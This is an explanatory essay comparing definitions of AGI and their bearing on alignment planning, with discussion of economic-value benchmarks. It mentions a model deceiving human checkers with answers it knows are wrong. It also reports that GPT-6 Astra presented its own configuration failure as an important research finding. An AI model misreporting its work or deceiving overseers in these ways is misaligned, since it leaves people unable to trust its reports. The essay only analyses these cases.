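# Competing definitions of AGI and superhuman AI, and why they matter for alignment planning

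## What do people mean by AGI, and why is there no agreed definition?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means artificial intelligence with broad, roughly human-level ability. Narrow AI, by contrast, is built for one kind of task, such as reading zip codes, filtering spam or playing chess. A narrow system can be extremely good at its task. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. Several of the largest AI companies say they intend to build AGI, some government strategies refer to it, and forecasters publish estimates of when it will arrive. But people disagree about what counts as "broad" and "human-level", so the same system can be an AGI by one definition and fall well short by another.

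Breadth is different from skill, as the journalist George Musser illustrated in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026). He contrasted the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text), which were general but barely articulate. A collection of narrow skills may not amount to generality either. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an imaginary "Kludge AI" that engineers assemble from the best narrow programs of the day. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. MIRI conceded that individual people have much the same profile, but the Kludge AI might well lack the ability to solve fairly arbitrary new problems and to apply what it learns in one field to another.

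Many people care about the term AGI because they worry about whether anyone could control such a system. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that the system must continue to do so as it becomes more capable. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, for instance by giving answers that it knows are wrong but that human checkers will accept. They use "knowingly" loosely, to include a bias the model picked up in training. An AI that overloads a power line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance has made a mistake rather than shown misalignment, and ordinary safety engineering does a good deal to prevent mistakes.

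Alignment planning means deciding which safety work to do, who should do it, and before which level of AI capability it has to be ready. Shah and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which developers have to prepare for a sufficiently severe harm before they have clear evidence that the dangerous ability exists. Planners therefore have to choose a capability level in advance. Shah and colleagues chose systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they left the new risks of superintelligence (AI far beyond humans in nearly all domains) to later work. They also thought it plausible that powerful AI would exist by 2030, so they favored measures that developers can add quickly to current training methods. A lower level, or one that included physical tasks, would change both the deadline and the list of work, so a promise to finish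 the work before AGI arrives sets no clear deadline unless it defines AGI.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, warned that molecular manufacturing and fully automated military production would push rival powers toward striking first. The paper defines advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can take a human's place in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations, such as running a mine or a factory, flying an airplane, or planning a battle. These systems do not have to be conscious.

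The phrase did not catch on, and a second group arrived at it independently. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that "in 2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which Legg co-wrote, gives the date as 2001. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

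The term "strong AI" already existed, but it implied that everyone else's AI was weak, and the philosopher John Searle had used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Goertzel was not entirely happy with "artificial general intelligence" either, because he thought no real-world intelligence would ever be totally general. Yann LeCun now rejects the term for a similar reason.

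The name also implied a criticism of the rest of the field. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says it appealed to researchers who thought projects like Deep Blue had lost sight of the original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, then an AI researcher and now a professor of ethics and technology, heard it as "a pejorative". It split the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time on small problems, which Bryson thinks was arbitrary because many of the small problems, including game-playing, later helped machine intelligence advance. Goertzel's objections to "Real AI" and "weak AI" suggest that he wanted to avoid insulting other researchers, though "narrow" was still a milder form of the same insult.

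Legg later co-founded DeepMind, and OpenAI put AGI into its charter in 2018. According to METR's *AGI*, a 2025 overview by a nonprofit that tests AI systems, xAI and DeepSeek have also said they intend to build AGI. But Hendrix (2025) notes in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* that experts at Meta and Anthropic quibble with the term.

The meaning of AGI shifted as the term spread. Mitchell describes how common definitions dropped physical tasks, including the mines and airplanes in Gubrud's account, once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. More recently, the level of ability the term implies has also risen. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence,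 or something about consciousness or a soul.

### Five questions that separate the definitions

Most definitions of AGI fit in one sentence and leave a lot out. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, takes the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" and asks which humans, at which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The answers largely determine whether a system counts as AGI. It helps to split the definition into five questions.

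Definitions of AGI differ in which tasks they count. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, distinguishes four scopes: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do. OpenAI counts economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts ten mental abilities from a standard psychological theory of human cognition and leaves out motor skills. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus includes cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen among his tests, so a system without a robot body fails one of them however clever it is. Nobody has found a single task that can stand in for all the others. As MIRI recounts, Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core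 of human intellect, and as late as 1976 I. J. Good thought a grandmaster-level program would bring us very close to machine "ultra-intelligence". Narrow programs later won at chess without bringing AGI any nearer.

The choice of comparison group matters about as much. Morris and colleagues grade general systems against an unskilled person, then against the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, sampling only people who have the skill in question (they would measure English writing against literate, fluent speakers). Hendrycks and colleagues compare with "a well-educated adult", but full marks on their scale require mastery of all ten abilities, which is more than a college degree guarantees. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, lists a definition that requires matching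 the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "human-level" has no fixed reference point. That is true of the phrase on its own, but it is less of a problem for a definition that specifies a percentile and a population, as Morris and colleagues do, though most one-line definitions specify neither.

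Definitions also differ on whether a system must already be able to do a task or only be able to learn it. A bright twenty-two-year-old cannot do most jobs but could learn many of them, and a definition that demands performance on the first day would count that person as narrow. For this reason, the roboticist Murray Shanahan's definition, which Morris and colleagues discuss, requires only that a system can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can. Both approaches have a known weakness. According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), a large enough collection of narrow skills can come close to passing a list of tasks without having whatever the list was meant to detect, while a learning test needs an account of what learning is. For example, it is unclear whether a model has learned anything if it picks up a new format from three examples in the user's prompt and loses it when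 the conversation ends. Goldfeder and colleagues still prefer learning, because speed of adaptation can be measured, whereas the list of tasks to check never stops growing.

People disagree about how reliable a system must be to count as AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of that time were already AGIs because of their breadth. Morris and colleagues answered that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but is not reliably correct, does not yet perform well enough to qualify. An average score does not settle whether a model is reliable enough. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) warns that small changes in phrasing or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so a model may do very well on average and still be hard to use because its user cannot predict where it will make errors.

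Finally, definitions differ on how much human help the system may have. OpenAI asks for "highly autonomous" systems. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from ability, and they would call a system an AGI once it has shown it can do the work, even if nobody deploys it. Tools raise a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search and very long prompts as "contortions" that cover up a weak memory. But an employer who looks only at the finished report would not care whether the system used such aids, and human workers also use notebooks to help them remember.

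The table shows how OpenAI, Marcus and LeCun answer. LeCun and his co-authors do not want a definition of AGI, so the last column gives their replacement for AGI, superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI).

| | OpenAI's charter | Marcus | LeCun and co-authors (SAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks? | Most economically valuable work | A flexible, general range; his tests include cooking | Anything important that humans do, plus useful tasks they cannot do |
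| Which humans? | "Humans", not specified; the system must outperform them | "Human intelligence", not specified; the system must match it | Not specified; the system must exceed them |
| Do or learn? | Do | Both, since flexibility implies learning | Learn, and quickly |
| How reliably? | Not stated | At least as reliably as humans | Not stated |
| How much human help? | Little ("highly autonomous") | Not stated, though "resourcefulness" suggests little | Not stated |

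None of the three definitions specifies which humans to compare a system with. Two people who both accept OpenAI's wording can therefore disagree about whether the same system is AGI, because one compares it with a median office worker and the other with a leading surgeon.

### Jagged capabilities

For a long time these differences seemed academic. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains why in a 2026 essay on the term. If AI had advanced smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, a system that met one definition of AGI would have met the others at roughly the same time. Real systems have instead developed jagged capabilities, meaning they are far better than humans at some tasks and far worse at others.

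The image of a "jagged technological frontier" comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI help made the consultants substantially better at some realistic tasks and worse at others that looked similar. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release from February, reports the same pattern in the leading systems of 2025, which reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the unevenness by scoring ten abilities separately, each worth a tenth of the total. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when they tested it in 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and nothing for storing new long-term memories. The researchers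 warn against relying on the total, because a system could score 90% with a zero for memory storage and would then work under a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability as well.

Two definitions of AGI can lead to opposite conclusions about the same systems. Suppose the economy consists of ten equally valuable kinds of task, and a skilled person scores 80 out of 100 on each. System A scores 95 on eight of them and 0 on the other two, which are remembering last month's instructions and handling a situation unlike any in its training. System B scores 76 on all ten, so both systems average 76. Under a definition that requires better-than-human performance at most valuable tasks, which is roughly OpenAI's, System A is an AGI because it beats the person at eight tasks, and System B is not because it beats the person at none. A definition closer to Marcus's requires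 a system to stay near human reliability in every situation, say never more than ten points below the person. Only System B meets that definition, because System A scores 0 on two tasks.

If every system improved evenly, as System B might, the two definitions would cause little trouble. System B met the reliability test when it reached 70 on every task, and it will meet the economic test once it passes 80. System A already meets the economic test, but improving on its eight strong tasks will not bring it closer to meeting the reliability test. Perfect scores on all eight would raise its average to 80, but it would still score zero on the other two.

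For safety planning, the order in which a system gains abilities can matter more than whether it counts as AGI. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. If one of System A's eight strong tasks is breaking into computer networks, it is already dangerous, whatever it is called. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that dangerous capabilities may come before AGI under any definition.

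Aguilera Briones doubts that more evidence about AI systems would bring people to agree on what counts as AGI. Calling something intelligent is partly a value judgment, so people who know exactly what a system can do may still disagree about whether it qualifies, and a company whose revenue or regulation depends on the answer has reason to prefer one threshold to another. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the concept of AGI has not helped AI researchers converge on shared goals. The best defense of using the term loosely is MIRI's 2013 argument that people did useful work on numbers and self-driving cars without defining either precisely. Toner accepts a similar argument for the early years, when every version of AGI was so far off that a vague term was enough. But she objects that AI systems are now inside the "fuzzy cloud" of things the word can mean, past some people's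 definitions and well short of others'. A common definition would also settle only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that even with the definition held fixed, people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

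## What does OpenAI's economic-value definition require?

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This wording matters because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and the Charter's promise to assist a rival project have both depended on what counts as AGI. But testing a system against the definition requires several decisions that the Charter leaves open, and different decisions can lead to opposite verdicts.

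### The choices inside the sentence

The words "highly autonomous" rule out a system that needs constant help, but they set no limit on occasional help. Somebody has to explain a task to an AI, give it the right files and check the result, much as a manager does for a new employee. A lenient evaluator would allow all of this help, but a strict one would measure how much of the work the human still does, because a system that needs an hour of expert checking for every report replaces much less labor than one would expect from its success rate.

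"Outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans the system must outperform, or by what measure. A contract review that is slightly worse than a lawyer's, but costs a hundredth as much and takes a minute, might suit a small business and be useless to a bank. A system that always equals human quality has matched people without outperforming them. Human workers also use AI now, so anyone applying the definition has to decide whether the humans in the comparison may use it. An AI could beat an accountant who works alone but lose to the same accountant using that AI.

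"Most" presumably means more than half, but that could be more than half of jobs, wages or tasks. Suppose an economy has 80 jobs that pay 1 each and 20 jobs that pay 6 each. An AI that outperforms humans in the 20 well-paid jobs covers 20% of jobs but 60% of wages (120 out of 200), so it is an AGI only if "most" refers to wages. Counting tasks can give a different answer. If every job consists of ten tasks and the AI is better than people at nine of them, it outperforms humans at 90% of tasks but can't do any job from start to finish.

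"Economically valuable work" normally means work that somebody pays for, which leaves out most housework and raising one's own children. The Charter does not exempt physical work, so on a plain reading roofing and nursing count. Some work is also valuable partly because a person does it. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives several reasons why an occupation may survive even if AI can do many of its tasks, including customers who want to deal with a human and institutions that need one they can hold accountable. It is hard to say what outperforming people would mean in such a job.

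### Nilsson's employment test

The idea of judging AI by paid work is older than OpenAI. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a founding researcher of AI, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation. In a passage that Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes, he wrote that "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and suggested measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do. MIRI considered this more demanding than Goertzel's proposal that a robot should earn a university degree by taking classes like any other student. That seems right, since a degree prepares someone for only a few of the jobs that people do.

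Nilsson's test covered manual jobs as well as desk jobs. Slides for a lecture about it listed a computer programmer and a financial examiner alongside a housekeeping cleaner and a roofer's helper. Goldfeder and colleagues regard the Charter definition as an echo of Nilsson's idea, though the Charter does not mention Nilsson. OpenAI's definition is stricter than Nilsson's because machines must do the work better than people, not just be able to do it, but looser because they need to do only most of the work.

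OpenAI also has a vaguer definition. Its essay on preparing for AGI describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and its About page still used that phrase in November 2026. This definition does not mention autonomy or work, let alone a majority of work. A system that could only answer questions, but did so brilliantly, might be "generally smarter" than people and still not meet the Charter's definition, because it could not clean a hotel room or run a project unaided. OpenAI could therefore announce AGI in the looser sense well before it had built what the Charter describes.

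### The case for judging AI by its work

Someone using the Charter definition does not have to decide whether a system understands what it is doing or thinks the way people do, because employers and customers already judge work every day. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition but agree on this point. They set aside whether an AI has inner experience because that question gives engineers no test that a system could fail.

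The definition also concerns something people outside the field have reason to care about, whereas a high score on a reasoning test has no direct connection to their lives. If machines outperform humans at most of the work people do for a living, wages, tax revenue and workers' bargaining power will probably all change, whichever theory of intelligence is right.

Success across many kinds of work may also be good evidence of general ability. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) point out that electronic calculators replaced human calculators but could not do the jobs those people moved to next, because people have general cognitive skills and calculators do not. They argue that an AI able to automate all of today's remote work would probably have many of those skills and could take on new jobs as they appeared, provided it had not overfitted, meaning that its ability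 extended beyond the examples it learned from. Without that condition, a company could in principle meet the Charter definition with a larger version of MIRI's Kludge AI that used a separate narrow program for each occupation.

### Work that AI makes cheap counts for less

Economic value is also an unstable measure, because AI changes the value of the work it does. Suppose an economy consists of software work, on which buyers spend 40 a year, and care work, on which they spend 60. An AI outperforms humans at all of the software work and none of the care work, so by value it outperforms them at 40% of all work. Competition then cuts the price of software work by 90%, while buyers keep buying the same amount. Spending on software falls to 4 and total spending to 64, so the AI's share falls to 4/64, or about 6%, even though it can still do everything it could before.

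A system could even stop being an AGI this way without itself changing. If software had started at 60 and care at 40, the AI would have met the definition with 60% of all work by value. After the same fall in price, software would be worth 6 and the AI's share would be 6/46, or about 13%, so it would no longer meet the definition.

How far the share falls depends on how buyers respond. If the price of software fell to a tenth and buyers bought ten times as much, spending would return to 40 and the AI's share to 40%. OpenAI allows for this kind of response in its work on the jobs transition, where it notes that lower costs can raise demand enough for employment in an industry to grow. But a measure of what an AI can do shouldn't depend on how much software people want to buy.

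The obvious remedy is to fix a base year and keep using its prices and quantities. In base-year terms, the AI in the first example outperforms humans at 40% of work both before and after the price cut. Mazeika and colleagues use a fixed bundle of work for a measure they call "autoflation". They add up the lowest cost of getting an acceptable result on each project, from a human or an AI, and calculate how far the total has fallen below the cost of having humans do everything. If the AI does the software work for the new price of 4, the bundle in the example costs 64 instead of 100, which is autoflation of 36%. This measure counts the price cut as a saving, even though the cut made the AI look weaker as a share of spending.

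The drawback of a base year is that its list of work goes out of date. Suppose buyers spend the 36 they have saved on a new service that only humans can provide. Total spending returns to 100, and the AI's share is 4% of current work but still 40% of base-year work. The base-year figure is better for tracking whether the AI has become more capable, and the current figure is better for judging how much paid work still needs people. The Charter does not specify which figure OpenAI means or which year to use as the base, though 2018 would be a natural choice.

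### The closest measurements

No one has run the Charter's test on the whole economy, but two benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) come fairly close for parts of it. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and selected the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in each. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance and frequency. Of the 831 occupations with wage data, this left 44, which together earn about $3 trillion a year. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work. Other professionals from the same occupation compare the AI's work with a human's without being told which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie.

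The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI systems on projects that freelancers have already completed, mostly for paying clients. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished product. The work ranges from architecture and 3D modeling to video and data analysis. Three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

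| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | 240 projects in 23 categories |
| Average time for a human | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Human comparison | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | The freelancer who did the project |
| Best score at launch (2025) | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The last row is the most striking because the same model matches or beats professionals on about 85% of GDPval tasks but only about 6% of Remote Labor Index projects. The GDPval figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, published with the model's release in April. The Remote Labor Index figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, in which Anthropic's Fable 5 had the top score, 15.8%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported the top score as 16.1%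 in July. Even 16.1% is far from the "most" in OpenAI's definition, although it is more than six times the best result when the benchmark launched.

Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), published with the AI-tracking research group Epoch AI, helps explain the gap. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, and the products are usually ordinary office documents. Remote Labor Index projects take longer and mostly call for images, video or 3D models, which AI systems have more trouble with than text. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

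The meaning of a GDPval score also depends on whether a tie counts as outperforming. The 84.9% includes ties. Brand and Burnham break down the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting, whose 71% consisted of 50% wins and 21% ties. That model outperformed the professionals on more than half of the tasks only if ties count. The judging is also less precise than these percentages suggest, since Patwardhan and colleagues report that their expert graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. The comparison was not perfectly blind either, because graders could sometimes guess from the style which work came from an AI, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

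Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94% of the time, but agreement was easier to reach because nearly all the AI work failed, and two judges who reject almost everything will almost always agree. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work improves. The results also depend a lot on whether one counts projects or money. At launch the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were mostly low-priced, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%.

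Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) present a third benchmark in *GDPx*. They argue against weighting tasks by share of GDP because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the most advanced systems bring the highest returns. They test chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading and eight other fields, and deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% in November 2026. Their approach makes sense for an investor but fits the Charter poorly, because "most economically valuable work" includes much ordinary work in offices, shops and hospitals.

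These scores all measure quality better than autonomy. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, someone has already worked out what the client wants, gathered the files and written the instructions, and the AI gets one attempt and cannot ask questions. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions left out some of the context. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would not mean AI could take over whole jobs. They expect people in these occupations to spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as programmers already do. A system that leaves those three tasks to people would not be "highly autonomous" on a strict reading of the term.

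### Being able to do the work and actually doing it

A system may be able to do a job years before anyone uses it for that job. Patwardhan and colleagues call figures on adoption and growth "lagging indicators" because electricity, airplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. The Charter's word "outperform" fits ability better than adoption, since a system can be better than humans at work it has not yet been given. Even so, people often cite economic statistics as evidence for or against AGI.

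By early 2026, AI had spread widely without changing the economy much. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market release, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), who did most of their analysis by June, concluded that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. They judged its effect on overall productivity growth to be small so far, and attributed a recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate generative AI.

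OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found that businesses that subscribe to ChatGPT are using it more. Between April 20 and November 22, weekly requests per active user rose 1.4-fold overall and 3.5-fold for OpenAI's most advanced reasoning models, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). The study also found that, across 19 types of department, usage tended to grow faster where a new model had improved more on GDPval. The correlation was only 0.34, which could easily be chance with 19 data points, so this is weak evidence that GDPval scores help predict what businesses do with AI.

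One explanation for why high benchmark scores have had so little effect on productivity is that AI has the ability but organizations are slow to use it. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues provide some support for this in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex, OpenAI's tool for handing work to AI agents. Nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, and it has largely replaced ChatGPT there for business purposes, while use elsewhere is lower and less consistent. Since the tool is much the same in both places, some of the difference must come from the users and their circumstances. However, OpenAI's employees aren't typical users, because they know the product unusually well and much of their work is the kind Codex does best.

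The other explanation is that benchmarks make the systems look more able than they are. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standard Epoch expects of employees. The two best models, one of them OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Work like that saves an employer some time but still needs a competent person to find the mistakes.

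Hong and colleagues also ran into a small version of the software-and-care problem. They dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Anthropic's Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The average score therefore covers only tasks that AI still fails, and would have been higher if they had kept the original list.

Both explanations are probably partly true. If slow adoption is the main reason for the weak productivity figures, a system that meets the Charter definition could exist for years before the figures reflect it, and safety planners who waited for them would start too late. If the main reason is lack of ability, the figures are better evidence that no such system exists yet. The best way to tell which explanation matters more is to test systems directly on realistic work.

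### Can anyone assess it?

Goldfeder and colleagues think the definition fails as a goal for the field. They say a useful definition must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. Their table of failed definitions includes the Charter's wording twice, with a different fault each time. In one entry, which credits the wording to Morris and colleagues, they call it inconsistent because economically valuable tasks are only a subset of all tasks and so are not general. In the other, under OpenAI's name, they call it impossible to assess because systems would have to be tested against an ever-growing set of tasks.

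The first complaint concerns the name. Even if "general" is the wrong word for a system that outperforms humans at most paid work, someone could still check whether a given system does so. The second is less serious because economists routinely measure things that keep changing and that nobody could count in full. To track inflation, statisticians choose a basket of goods, collect a sample of prices, and update the basket as people's spending changes. Researchers could sample work the same way by fixing a base year, drawing tasks at random from each occupation in proportion to its wages, and adding new occupations every few years. GDPval is a rough first attempt at something like this. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to measure how quickly a system learns new tasks, but that also requires a sample, because someone has to choose which important tasks the system should learn.

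Current measurements cover much less work than the definition does. GDPval leaves out manual work, communication between people, and tasks that depend on a company's own software or on knowledge that workers rarely write down. The Remote Labor Index leaves out physical work, teamwork and projects that involve talking to the client. A system could score 100% on both without showing that it can fix a roof, calm a patient or manage a team. Whether it outperformed humans at "most" work would depend on how much of the economy consists of jobs like those.

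## What does Gary Marcus's definition require?

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, requires an AGI to be flexible and general, with "resourcefulness and reliability" at least on a par with those of human intelligence. His definition focuses on the unusual cases that an average score can hide. It comes from a May 2022 open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, which he wrote the day after Musk predicted AGI by 2029.

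### Flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability

Marcus's examples give a fair idea of what each of these qualities means, though the letter doesn't define them. Flexibility means coping with situations unlike those in the system's training. Marcus complained in 2016 that driverless cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but struggled with snow, rain or anything they had not seen before. A person who learned to drive in California can usually get through a first snowstorm by slowing down and leaving more room.

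Resourcefulness means making do with incomplete information and whatever is at hand. A good cook in an unfamiliar kitchen guesses which drawer holds the knives, and beats the eggs with a fork if there is no whisk. Marcus thinks a household robot would need far more intelligence than a driverless car, because homes vary much more than roads do and each has its own hazards.

Reliability means doing what the user asked every time, or admitting that it can't be done. In a 2023 essay, Marcus wrote that an AGI should do what people ask, decline what it cannot do, and "have the wisdom to know the difference". By that standard, a system that answers 90 questions correctly and declines the other 10 may be more useful than one that answers all 100 and gets 5 wrong, because the first system's user knows which answers to trust.

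Marcus stresses these qualities because of what he calls the long tail problem. Current techniques learn everyday situations well because there is plenty of data on them, but there is very little data on each rare situation. Suppose ordinary conditions make up 98% of driving, and thousands of rare ones, such as a mattress on the highway, make up the other 2%. A car that handles only ordinary conditions would score 98% on a random sample of driving. Another million miles of practice would be mostly ordinary driving, so the score would barely improve and the car would still need a human at the wheel. Marcus's own example was a Tesla that crashed into a jet at a mostly empty airport when someone "summoned" it.

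People can often use general knowledge to reason through a rare case. Marcus argued that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, would not solve the problem of rare cases alone, and that seven years might be too short to develop the other tools and combine them. He didn't call the problem unsolvable for machines. The letter's description of reading and language comprehension as weak points of deep learning has aged badly, since Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing three years later. His argument about rare cases has held up better, because any system that learns mainly from examples will have fewer examples of rarer events.

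### Why beating most people is a weaker standard

Shane Legg, who had proposed the name AGI to Goertzel, said in 2022 that he was happy with Marcus's definition, according to a note Marcus added to the letter. In 2023 Legg instead defined AGI as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. Marcus called this a subtle redefinition that dramatically moved the goalposts, and summarized it as "beats most (untrained) humans most of the time".

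That kind of standard is weaker partly because untrained people are bad at many things. If a typical person gets 70 out of 100 long multiplications right, an AI that gets 80 right has beaten the person, but its error rate would still be unacceptable in a calculator. Marcus also distrusts the tests that companies use to show that a machine has beaten people. If a model saw the answers to a law or medical exam during training, its score is weak evidence of how it will handle a new problem.

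Marcus's summary is a little unfair to Legg, who demanded considerable breadth by writing "virtually all" tasks. Several of Marcus's counterexamples, such as summarizing a text without making things up or sticking to the rules of chess, are things that typical people did better than machines in 2023. They show that AI had not yet met Legg's standard, not that the standard was too low. The calculator argument is better because it applies even to a machine that has overtaken the typical person.

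### The bets with Musk and Brundage

Marcus's letter also offered Musk a $100,000 bet on five tasks, adapted from a list Marcus wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Marcus predicted that AI would be unable to do them in 2029, and Musk would win if AI could do at least three. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system must do all three, because three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". Soon after the letter, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) announced a larger stake in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Musk had not replied a week after the letter. A later open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, raised the offer again, this time against Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025.

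Marcus did find someone to bet against him, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they set out ten tasks on December 30, 2024. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident to expect to break even. According to an update, however, readers should not infer anything about Marcus's confidence from the odds. They left out physical tasks so that the result would not depend on robot hardware.

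A panel of judges with wide discretion will decide the outcome. The AI cannot be ten completely separate systems, one for each task, but modest tailoring is allowed, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Both men agreed that success on eight tasks would be "strong evidence" of generality.

| Task | Musk offer (2029) | Brundage bet (2027) | Position in late 2026 |
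|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | Yes | Yes | Unchecked |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Yes | Yes | Unchecked |
| Work as a competent cook in any kitchen | Yes | No | Unmet |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language request | Yes | Yes | Probably unmet |
| Turn arbitrary published proofs into machine-checkable form | Yes | Yes | Probably close |
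| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | No | Yes | Partly shown |
| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human help | No | Yes | Arguable |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | No | Yes | Unchecked |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | No | Yes | Unchecked |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human help | No | Yes | Unchecked |
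| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help | No | Yes | Unchecked |

AI has not necessarily failed the six tasks marked "unchecked". Assessing them requires careful trials with new films, books or legal problems, and the opinions of judges who don't have to rule until the deadline has passed.

### What the evidence shows so far

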